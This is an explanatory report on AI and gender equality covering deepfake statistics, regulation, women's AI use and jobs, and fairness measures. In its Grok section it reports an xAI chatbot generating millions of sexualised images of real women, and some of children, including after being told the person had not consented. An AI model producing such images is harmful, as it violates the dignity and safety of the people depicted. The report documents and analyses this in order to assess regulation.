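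Baerbock's version probably mixed the two reports, because 96 per cent was the share of deepfake videos that were sexual in 2019, and 99 per cent was the share of sexual ones that showed women in 2023. The mistake makes little difference, since sexual videos of women are 97 per cent of all deepfake videos with the 2023 figures (0.98 × 0.99) and 95 per cent with Baerbock's. The age of the data is a bigger problem, because even the newer count is from 2023, when far fewer people could generate a realistic video. Both counts also cover only videos, and nobody has shown what share of deepfakes is sexual in 2026. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by academics from around the world, used the 2019 count in its 2025 edition and gave similar figures in its 2026 edition, so agreement between well-known publications is not independent evidence.

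Newer research measures something narrower than the share of all deepfakes. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) examined a single website in November 2023, which hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The American Sunlight Project, which Cerise and colleagues cited, searched for each person on a list of possible victims and found sexual deepfakes of about one in six women in the US Congress. This method measures risk better because it gives the share of a known group that has been targeted. Researchers could repeat the search each year or extend it to other parliaments.

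The statistic accurately reflects that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly depict women, at least on the websites researchers have examined. It does not reliably indicate how many women are affected, and it cannot show whether the problem is growing.

### Grok and the regulators

Much better numbers exist for Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, though they cover only a few days. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it on X to make sexualised pictures of real women, and of children, from ordinary photographs.

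Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January and another to identify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, as described in The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, again with the help of AI:

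12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests about 23,000 in total. With so few images in the sample, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate for the estimated 3 million at about 190 images a minute.

These estimates are more reliable than the percentages for deepfake videos, because CCDH knew the total and sampled it at random. People have still overstated them. Posetti and colleagues described the three million images as "nudified", but CCDH's term was "sexualised", which is broader. Vergnolle wrote that Grok had made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's figure is an estimate, not a minimum. A count of images also can't show how many of the adults in them had agreed to be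 depicted that way.

On 9 January X said that only paying users could edit images, but The Star reported that other users could still digitally undress people. On 14 January X restricted the feature further. According to Engadget, the separate Grok app reportedly continued to digitally undress real people after that.

Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) records that Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March from accounts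 that Ofcom controlled.

On 14 October, Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. It also narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, because X had changed its systems to keep pornography from users who had not proved their age. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that a Reuters investigation had found Grok still making sexualised images even when users told it outright that the person had not consented. Nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open.

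The European Commission was no faster. Its investigation falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied the case, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argued that X should have covered Grok because it was either part of X or closely connected with it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission had still not reached a decision, while the US government was pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less strictly.

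In the Grok case, outside pressure led X to change the product within about two weeks of the scandal, long before Ofcom or the Commission had made a decision. But the company chose which changes to make, and the separate app was an obvious gap.

### The European ban on nudification

On 2 December, a day before Vergnolle's article, a new prohibition in the EU's AI Act took effect. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced it as a ban on nudification apps, but it applies to AI systems more generally. As quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), it covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel rule bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse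 material.

The ban makes it illegal to put such a system on the market, put it into service or use it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, a developer of a general image generator can comply by building in adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The ban is therefore one of the few laws that put a duty on the developer before anyone is harmed, which is close to what UN Women means by acting at every stage.

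The ban's effect on individuals is less clear. The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is more likely to fall under national criminal law than under the ban.

The ban is too recent to have had a measurable effect, and companies don't yet know exactly what counts as an adequate safeguard. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

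Vergnolle doubted that Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the DSA against X. Her criticism is fair for a platform of that size. But the DSA's risk duties apply only to very large platforms, so they would not cover a small nudification app with its own website. The ban does cover such apps in law. Its enforcement will still depend on authorities that are willing to fine a large American company, so the outcome of the DSA case matters for the ban too.

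Software that people can copy is harder to ban. The nudification app DeepNude had 95,464 active users in June 2019, and its developers took it offline within days of a critical article. Other people soon repackaged and distributed the program, and two websites began selling what they claimed was a better version. A fine can stop a company from selling an app but can't remove the copies already on private computers. The more realistic aim is to make nudification harder to find and pay for. Cerise and colleagues therefore wanted search engines, app stores, web hosts and payment companies to share responsibility.

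### American and British law

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent. According to Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, platforms must also remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours, whether it is real or a deepfake. The victim does not have to prove that AI made it. But the Act does little about the tools used to make deepfakes, and the deadline starts only when someone reports the image. A picture can reach a whole school in much less than 48 hours. There is little public evidence so far on how often platforms meet the deadline.

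Britain uses both criminal law and regulation. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it illegal to share digitally manipulated explicit images. Cerise and colleagues criticised it for not covering the creation of such images, which Parliament addressed in separate legislation in 2025. Platforms must also protect users from illegal content. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

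The Grok case exposed a gap in the British rules. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act covers an AI chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the internet or produces pornographic material, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could investigate Grok's images on X because X is a social network. If a person makes the same image in a private conversation with a chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot may have no duty under the Act.

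Criminal laws also help only if the police enforce them. In UN Women's survey, 25 per cent of women had reported online violence to the police. Only one in ten of those women said their report led to charges, and 27 per cent said the police were reluctant or refused to investigate. Almost a quarter felt officers blamed them. These results cover all online violence in many countries, so they can't be used to judge the British or American law. But they suggest that a new offence will change little where the police don't investigate existing ones.

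### Free expression and wrongful removal

Platforms may face a penalty for leaving up a reported image, but usually risk only annoying a user if they remove a lawful one. A short deadline strengthens the incentive to remove images before checking them. Someone could use false reports to take down a news photograph, a work of art or a health guide. People who publish lawful sexual material, including women who do so by choice, are especially exposed to such removals.

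Automatic filters can wrongly flag many images even when they seem accurate. Suppose a platform checks a million images, 1,000 of which are abusive. If its filter catches 95 per cent of the abusive images and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will flag 950 abusive images and 9,990 that are not abusive.

| Images | Total | Flagged by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 1,000 | 950 |
| Lawful | 999,000 | 9,990 |

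More than nine in ten of the flagged images would be lawful. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever abusive images are a small share of what a filter checks. If the platform checks only reported images, the abusive share is much higher, so the same filter makes far fewer mistakes per correct removal. This is a reason to base removal on reports, with a person to review doubtful cases and a quick way to appeal.

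As worded, the EU ban makes an exception only for consent, so it would apply to a realistic nude image of a president made as political satire. Supporters can answer that the ban is narrow. It doesn't affect drawings that nobody would mistake for a photograph or fake videos of clothed politicians, and satirists have many other ways to make their point. The loss to satire seems small compared with the harm, though a court may one day have to decide a case where the loss is more serious.

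Abuse also restricts expression. Forty-one per cent of the women in UN Women's survey said they censored themselves on social media because of online violence, and 19 per cent did so at work. Among women journalists, self-censorship on social media rose from 30 per cent in 2020 to 45 per cent in 2025. A law that reduces abuse may therefore leave more people free to speak, even if it causes some lawful images to be removed by mistake. Nobody can yet compare the two effects. That would require platforms to publish how many lawful images they remove, and researchers to show that the law made women feel safer.

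### Using AI against abuse

StopNCII, the most established tool, lets a person turn an intimate image into a hash, a short code that serves as its digital fingerprint. Participating platforms compare new uploads with the hash and block those that match. The tool carries little risk of wrongful removal, because it matches only images that someone has submitted. Cerise and colleagues wrote that this "prevents anyone from sharing" the image, but it works only on participating platforms. It also can't block a new fake in advance, because the fake would have a different hash.

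Other tools look for abusive language. AI Ally, which researchers in Australia designed with more than 230 young women and gender-diverse people, flags harassment on platforms such as Discord and helps the user keep evidence. The user decides how to respond. In France, similar software filters hateful messages to sports stars. These filters miss a lot because people who abuse women online invent euphemisms that the software doesn't recognise. The filters may also hide a serious threat from the person threatened, unless someone else reads the filtered messages.

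Chatbots can advise victims who are reluctant to go to the police. KEMI, a WhatsApp chatbot for West and Central Africa, explains in several local languages what a victim can do and where she can get help, and keeps no data that would identify her. Its developers held 41 workshops with survivors in six countries. CADE's *UN Women policy briefing explores how AI can address online gender-based violence* describes a 2026 paper that makes a similar case for AI in Asia and the Pacific, provided people design it ethically and govern it properly.

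Cerise and colleagues described who helped to design these tools, but not whether the tools reduced abuse or helped more victims get images removed. Wrong advice from a chatbot could also put a woman in danger. Before a government pays for a chatbot, it should test the advice with lawyers and support workers, then compare outcomes for women who use the chatbot with those for women who call an ordinary helpline.

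## Are women losing out as builders, users and workers?

Women helped to design several AI tools against online abuse, but they hold fewer than a third of jobs in AI. The evidence that women are losing out is strongest for builders, but it only shows who holds the jobs. There is little evidence that hiring more women would by itself make AI systems less biased. As users, women have caught up with men in some countries and on some products. As workers, they hold more of the jobs that AI could change most, but employment data have not shown that women are losing more jobs to AI than men in similar work.

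### Women's share of AI jobs

UN Women's figure of 30 per cent comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. The ILO cited it in March 2026 when announcing a research brief on generative AI and gender, but the figure is for 2022. Women's share of AI jobs was 4 percentage points lower in 2016. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach half in about 2052.

The ILO's announcement does not define the AI workforce. Its two numbers, 30 per cent and a rise of 4 points since 2016, probably come from the networking site LinkedIn, because the same numbers appeared in the World Economic Forum's 2023 gender gap report, which used LinkedIn data. LinkedIn identifies AI workers by the skills and jobs on their profiles, which is likely to miss many of the people in poorer countries who label training data for low pay.

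An older figure of 22 per cent, which the Forum and LinkedIn published in 2018, is still cited. It can't belong to the same series. The ILO's numbers imply a share of 26 per cent in 2016, so women's share would have had to fall by 4 points in two years and then rise by 8 in the next four. It is more likely that the definition of an AI worker changed.

Recently cited figures may also be old. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in February 2026 that women made up 26 per cent of the workforce in data and AI and 12 per cent in cloud computing (UN, 2026). Both figures match those the Forum published in December 2019.

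Women's share is much lower in senior and research jobs. UN Women's *AI & Gender Equality*, a page from its Asia-Pacific office, reports that women hold 16 per cent of AI research roles. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency, wrote in The Guardian Nigeria's *Women make up less than 30% of global AI workforce* that women hold about 15 per cent of leadership positions in AI. Figures from a UN report, cited in NDTV's *Women Face Higher Risk From AI In Workforce Than Men*, show a similar pattern in technology as a whole.

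| Group | Women's share |
|---|---|
| AI workforce, 2022 | 30% |
| AI research roles | 16% |
| Leadership positions in AI | about 15% |
| Technology workforce | 29% |
| Technology leadership | 14% |

If the figures for AI workers and AI leaders cover the same people, a man in AI is about 2.4 times as likely as a woman to be a leader:

(85 ÷ 70) ÷ (15 ÷ 30) ≈ 2.4

Every count has weaknesses, but women make up less than a third in all of them, which is too far below half for differences in definition to explain.

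### Would more women make AI less biased?

UN Women wrote that the shortage of women in AI was "compounding the problem" of bias. This is plausible, because people tend to notice failures that affect them, and two women, Buolamwini and Gebru, exposed the failures of facial analysis software. But one example isn't enough to show that women generally build less biased systems.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested that idea in *Biased Programmers?* with about 400 AI engineers, who each wrote a program to predict people's scores in a mathematics test. The researchers randomly assigned some engineers training data that represented the population and others a "dataset of convenience", a skewed sample of people who fitted common expectations about who is good at mathematics. They also varied the engineers' incentives, reminded some of them about bias and gave some of them technical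 advice.

The researchers then compared 8.2 million predictions with the real scores of 20,000 people. They also changed details about those people, as in a paired test. Because the engineers received their data at random, differences between the groups can't be due to skill or motivation.

Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who had it worked harder and responded more to incentives. But Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men. They also found none for engineers from minorities, or for those who showed little bias in a psychological test of how people associate gender with careers.

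They did find one advantage of a mixed group. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions from different groups improved accuracy. Suppose that two programs are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ² (a measure of how widely its errors spread), and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. The average of their predictions then has an error variance of:

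σ² × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

If, for illustration, the correlation were 0.8 for two men and 0.5 for a man and a woman, averaging would cut the variance by 10 per cent for the two men and 25 per cent for the mixed pair. A company gets this benefit only if it combines both people's work, so it would not get it by hiring a woman to write one program and a man to write another.

The experiment is a limited test of UN Women's claim. The engineers worked alone on a task the researchers had chosen. In a company, women might have more influence over which products to build, which groups to test and whether to delay a release, but the experiment did not cover those decisions. It also had too few women from minorities to rule out a modest difference for them. Still, it is direct evidence on the effect of who writes the code, and it suggests that a company with biased data should fix the data regardless of who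 is on the team.

More recently, *'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger‑Schons, 2024) examined how programmers' intention to correct bias relates to their sense of social responsibility and their preference for some groups to rank above others. This may help a manager decide whom to put in charge of fairness, but programmers who intend to correct bias may not produce less biased programs, and the study did not compare teams with more and fewer women.

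The ILO gave another reason to hire more women, one that does not depend on bias. It expects generative AI to create jobs in technology, and women will get fewer of them because they are underrepresented in the field. This argument is better supported because it relies only on employment figures.

### Do women use AI less than men?

The largest body of evidence on use is a review by Katelyn Cranney, Solène Delecourt and Rembrand Koning, which combines 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Ethier (2026), in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging*, reported that 47.8 per cent of the men and 39.3 per cent of the women had used generative AI, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. The 22 per cent in the headline is the relative difference, as men were 22 per cent more likely than women to have used it (47.8 ÷ 39.3 ≈ 1.22).

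That figure pools old and new studies. The relative gap narrowed over time but has stayed at around 16 per cent since early 2025. Himal Press' *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* (2026) reported the same 16 per cent from the World Bank's main annual report. The Bank took it from a review of 76 studies in more than 100 countries, evidently the same review, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

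In the United States, the gap in whether people use chatbots at all has nearly disappeared. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that half of men and 47 per cent of women used chatbots, compared with 39 and 28 per cent in 2024, based on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The question's wording changed slightly between the surveys, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but it changed for both sexes. Men and women still differ in how often they use chatbots and which ones they use.

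| American adults, February 2026 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 50% | 47% |
| Use them daily | 27% | 20% |
| Use them for tasks at work (employed adults) | 40% | 35% |
| Use ChatGPT | 44% | 44% |
| Use Gemini | 29% | 20% |
| Use Copilot | 22% | 13% |
| Think chatbots help their productivity | 35% | 25% |

OpenAI's data also show that women have caught up on ChatGPT. In the first weeks after its release in late 2022, up to 80 per cent of users were male, according to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people with typically feminine names accounted for most usage worldwide by June 2026. The company infers gender from users' names and leaves out people whose names are not typical of either gender.

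The review and OpenAI's data can both be right. The review covers many products, and ChatGPT may be unusual in appealing equally to women and men, as it does in Pew's survey. OpenAI's data also exclude its products for companies and schools and its coding tool, Codex, according to *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). If more men than women use those, the data understate men's use. Web traffic also suggests that men use AI more, since Ethier reported that women spend less time on the ten most visited AI websites and that the gap is growing for the most advanced products.

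*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. In 2024, 12 per cent used AI such as ChatGPT at work, and the rate was about 4 percentage points higher for men than for women. Since women were 46 per cent of the workers, this implies that about 14 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women used it, making men about 40 per cent more likely to do so. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so the gap may have changed a lot since then.

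*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that Italian women's odds of using generative AI were 60 per cent lower than men's. Odds are the ratio of users to non-users, so if half of the men in a group used it, 29 per cent of the women would (0.4 ÷ 1.4). After allowing for people's experience with other language technology, the gap in use was 5 percentage points among people aged 18 to 34 but 17.3 points among those over 65.

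### Why the gap persists, and where

Unequal access explains only part of the gap. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer women than men used generative AI tools even when both had the same chance to try them. The researchers worried that the gap would reinforce itself through the data that AI systems learn from.

Attitudes may explain some of the remaining gap in use. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), which used British surveys from 2023 and 2024, linked the gap in frequent use to women's greater concern about AI's effects on society. In Pew's survey, 33 per cent of American women expected AI to affect them badly over the next 20 years and 17 per cent expected it to affect them well, while men were evenly divided. Neither study shows that worry reduces use, because using a tool often may also make people worry about it less.

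Women may also have more to lose by using AI openly. The campaign group Lean In describes a study in which engineers used AI to help write code. The women were twice as likely as the men to be seen as less competent for it, although the code was the same. If that happens in ordinary workplaces, chatbot training will not remove this reason for women to avoid the tools.

In poorer countries, access is a much larger obstacle. Microsoft estimates that in early 2026, 27.5 per cent of working-age people in developed countries used generative AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in developing ones (The Star, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, 2026). Those figures don't separate women from men, but *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), from the mobile industry trade body GSMA, reports that women in low- and middle-income countries are 12 per cent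 less likely than men to use the internet on a phone. Himal Press reported that the World Bank blames the AI gap mainly on such unequal access. That can't be the main reason in the United States or Italy, where most women own a smartphone.

National income alone does not determine the gap. OpenAI found that masculine names predominated most among ChatGPT users in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. Feminine names were furthest ahead in a group that included Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, none of which is among the richest countries. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* says the gap in India has begun to narrow.

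This pattern also appears in a separate sample from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which collected complete chat histories from volunteers on Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks. Men were 77.2 per cent of the volunteers in India and 75.7 per cent in Pakistan, but women were 55.3 per cent in Brazil. The researchers warned that their sample did not represent each country's population. The proportions may reflect who does paid tasks online as much as who uses ChatGPT.

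### How the ILO scores jobs

UN Women wrote that women were "nearly twice as likely as men to hold jobs at high risk of automation". The claim is based on the ILO's research into exposure to AI, the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) set out the current method in *Generative AI and jobs*, which the ILO produced with NASK, a Polish research institute.

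The researchers started with a list of nearly 30,000 tasks from descriptions of occupations in Poland. They asked workers how far AI could automate a selection of these tasks, and experts reviewed the answers. Harrington counts more than 50,000 human assessments in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. The researchers then used AI models to extend the ratings to other tasks. Each task has a score from 0 (AI can do none of it) to 1 (AI can do all of it).

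An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. *ILO Working Paper*, a note from the European University Institute, lists scores including 0.36 for lawyers, 0.54 for executive secretaries and 0.55 for economists.

The index classifies an occupation by the average of its task scores and by how much they vary. In an invented example, an accounts clerk has three tasks with scores of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and an event manager has three with scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.15. Both average 0.65, but the clerk's job would count as more exposed because AI could do much of every task in it, while the manager keeps one task that AI does badly, such as calming an angry guest. The index has four levels of exposure, and 3.3 per cent of workers worldwide are in the highest, according to *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025).

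Scores are given to occupations, so male and female receptionists have the same score. Women's exposure is higher only because they do different jobs from men. The ILO pointed to secretaries, receptionists, payroll clerks and accounting assistants, who do a lot of routine work with text and numbers. More men than women work in construction, manufacturing and manual trades, where AI that produces text can do little. To take an invented example, if 10 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men did clerical work, and half of clerical jobs and no others were in the top exposure level, 5 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men would hold a job in that level.

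### Where "nearly twice as likely" comes from

The ratio depends heavily on what each source counts. NE Herald's *UN-led study reveals AI threatens one in four jobs* gives the 2025 index's worldwide shares for the highest level of exposure, and the ILO's press release on the index, republished by eTrade for all, gives those for high-income countries. The ILO's 2026 brief instead counted occupations, comparing those that women dominate with those that men dominate. The UN report that NDTV covered defined jobs "at risk" much more broadly, probably including every level of exposure.

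| What the figures count | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs "at risk", worldwide | 28% | 21% | 1.3 |
| Jobs in the highest level, worldwide | 4.7% | 2.4% | 2.0 |
| Jobs in the highest level, high-income countries | 9.6% | 3.5% | 2.7 |
| Exposed occupations, by which sex dominates them | 29% | 16% | 1.8 |
| Occupations in the highest categories, by which sex dominates them | 16% | 3% | 5.3 |

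The second row supports UN Women's sentence almost exactly. However, the ILO's 2026 announcement used "almost twice as likely" for the fourth row, which covers occupations with any exposure. If UN Women took the phrase from there, it misapplied a statement about exposed occupations to women in high-risk jobs, and its sentence is correct only by coincidence.

Counting occupations can mislead, because an occupation with a thousand workers counts as much as one with a million. It also leaves out women who work in occupations that men dominate. Shares of jobs are more useful to a government that wants to know how many women may need help. They show that more than 95 per cent of women worldwide, and more than 90 per cent in rich countries, work outside the highest level.

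Women in poor countries are less exposed mainly because fewer of them have office jobs. World Bank estimates reported by Himal Press put 14.2 per cent of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 4.5 per cent in developing countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make more productive were much closer, at 18.7 and 16.2 per cent. For women in developing countries, lack of access to AI may therefore be a larger problem than losing a job to it.

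### Exposure is not job loss

A high score means AI could do many of a job's tasks, not that an employer will use it for them or dismiss the worker. If software halves the time needed to process an invoice, a company can employ fewer clerks, process more invoices, or have its clerks spend more time chasing late payments. Gmyrek and colleagues expected most exposed jobs to change rather than disappear, a conclusion that UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) put in its headline. The ILO thought the most widespread effects would be on the quality of work, such as heavier workloads or closer monitoring.

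The prediction could be wrong in either direction. The European University Institute's note pointed out that a worker's job depends on what managers believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. A company may cut clerical staff after a persuasive sales presentation, then find it still needs them. The scores also date from 2025, and AI has become considerably more capable since.

### What employment data show

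The most detailed evidence on actual jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records for millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

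The same project published its first results by gender in July, and *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes them. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Among young workers, 43.8 per cent of women were in the most exposed group, compared with 32.4 per cent of men. The table shows how fast their employment grew or shrank each year after late 2022.

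| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Women | Men | Women's growth minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed occupations | +1.3% | +2.7% | −1.4 points |
| Most exposed occupations | −4.5% | −2.5% | −2.0 points |

If the rates in the second row continued for three and a half years, employment in the most exposed occupations would fall by about 15 per cent for young women and 8 per cent for young men. But young women were also falling behind by 1.4 points a year in jobs that AI barely affects, so only the remaining 0.6 points of the annual gap in the most exposed jobs could reflect a stronger effect of AI on women. The researchers also found no noticeable relationship between the gender gap and exposure across all five groups.

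Their explanation was that women are more likely to work in the exposed occupations. This gives some support to UN Women's prediction that disruption "will fall hardest on women". If AI is reducing entry-level jobs in these occupations, it affects a larger share of young women than of young men, even if employers treat both the same.

Whether AI is the cause is still in dispute. Bharat Chandar, one of the researchers, told Lichtenberg that their results did not prove it. They had found that other explanations, including interest rates, remote work and education, did not fully account for the slowdown among young workers. But the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed most of the worsening in young people's prospects since 2023 to a general fall in job openings. The payroll data cover only the United States, which has an unusually flexible labour market, so they are a poor guide to countries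 where dismissing staff is harder or most women work informally.

### Who could find another job?

The harm from losing a job depends on how easily the person can find another. Lean In cites a 2026 study published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in which women were 86 per cent of the American workers who were both highly exposed to AI and least able to adapt. The researchers estimated workers' ability to adapt from their savings, their age, how well their skills transfer to other occupations and how many jobs their area offers.

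The group contains about 6.1 million people, or 4.2 per cent of the workers studied, and most of them do clerical and administrative work. About 5.2 million of the group, or 86 per cent, are women. If women are 47 per cent of all workers, that is roughly 8 per cent of working women, compared with about 1 per cent of working men.

Many other exposed workers are in a better position. Economists, who scored slightly above executive secretaries on the ILO's index, usually have degrees, savings and skills they can use in several industries. A 58-year-old secretary in a small town may have none of these, and the nearest similar job may be just as exposed. Help with retraining or lost income is therefore better aimed at the Brookings group than at everyone with a high exposure score.

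The estimate describes who would struggle after losing a job, but nobody has yet shown that these women are losing their jobs in unusual numbers. In the payroll data, the workers harmed so far are in their early twenties. They usually have few savings but have decades left to change occupation.

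## What would building in gender equality involve, and does it work?

Engineers can change how an AI system assesses, portrays or advises women, though not which occupations women work in. Companies, public authorities and researchers have tried to make such changes at every stage of the AI lifecycle. Many measures narrowed the gap they targeted, at least in tests. Some created a different gap, and there are few results from real use.

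### Two measures of fairness

Anyone who wants a system to treat women and men equally has to decide what to make equal. Fairness measures are formulas that compare a system's selections or errors between groups. Two common ones apply to systems that choose people, for example for a job or a training course.

Equal selection rates mean that the system chooses the same share of women as of men:

selected women ÷ all women = selected men ÷ all men

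Equal true positive rates mean that it chooses the same share of qualified women as of qualified men:

selected qualified women ÷ all qualified women = selected qualified men ÷ all qualified men

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a course, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The table shows three ways to choose among the applicants.

| Who gets a place | Selection rate, men | Selection rate, women | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women |
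|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 qualified people | 50% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 men and 40 women | 40% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| All 80 qualified people and 20 unqualified women | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

If the college admits everyone who is qualified, the true positive rates are equal but the selection rates are not. If it admits 40 people from each group, the selection rates are equal, but it turns away 10 qualified men and admits 10 unqualified women. It can make both rates equal only by admitting more unqualified women than unqualified men, as in the last row.

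Which measure is better depends partly on why fewer women are qualified. Women may have had less chance to train, or the people who judged the applicants may have marked women down, as in Suresh and Guttag's invented hiring case. Equal selection rates would then offset an earlier injustice that equal true positive rates would preserve. But the 10 qualified men who lose their places have done nothing wrong, and if the qualification matters for safety, taking unqualified people endangers others. In medicine, equal selection rates make little sense, because a test should find the people who are ill, however many of them are women. A supporter of gender equality could defend either measure, so a government that adopts UN Women's demand still has to make this value judgement itself.

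American regulators use a rule of thumb that the lower selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the higher one. In the first row of the table, the ratio is 60 per cent (30 ÷ 50). In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) caution that the rule may not apply in the EU. In their study of a Danish recruitment website, they compared selection rates among qualified candidates only, which is close to comparing true positive rates. They based that choice on earlier interviews with jobseekers, recruiters and companies.

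Other measures suit systems that select people for something unwelcome. Amsterdam developed a model, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, compares results from the model's first version for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

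| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and worse for Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, improving one of these measures tends to worsen another.

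### Assessment and consultation before building

Few public bodies have followed the usual advice on responsible AI as closely as Amsterdam. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city assessed its welfare model's effect on human rights, consulted outside experts and tested for bias. It excluded gender and nationality from the model, along with postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

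In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients. After the council objected, the city reduced the number of variables and removed age. The council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

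Consultation therefore changed the model's design but not the decision to build it, which was the council's main concern. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients' views. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in development because governments otherwise risk losing their trust. Keeping that trust is a good reason to consult people, but the recommendation isn't evidence that consultation reduces bias.

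As part of its preparations, the city also checked its human caseworkers for bias and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Smart Check's first version had the opposite bias and was 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men. If the city had tested only the model, it would not have known that the existing process treated women worse.

### Documenting and rebalancing data

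Documentation records where training data came from, whom they cover and what tests the developer has run. Amsterdam's entry on Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes the model's 15 data points, its historical training data and an analysis of bias. The city also gave journalists the code and several versions of the model. Documentation did not make the model fairer, but it helped Lighthouse Reports find a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not looked for.

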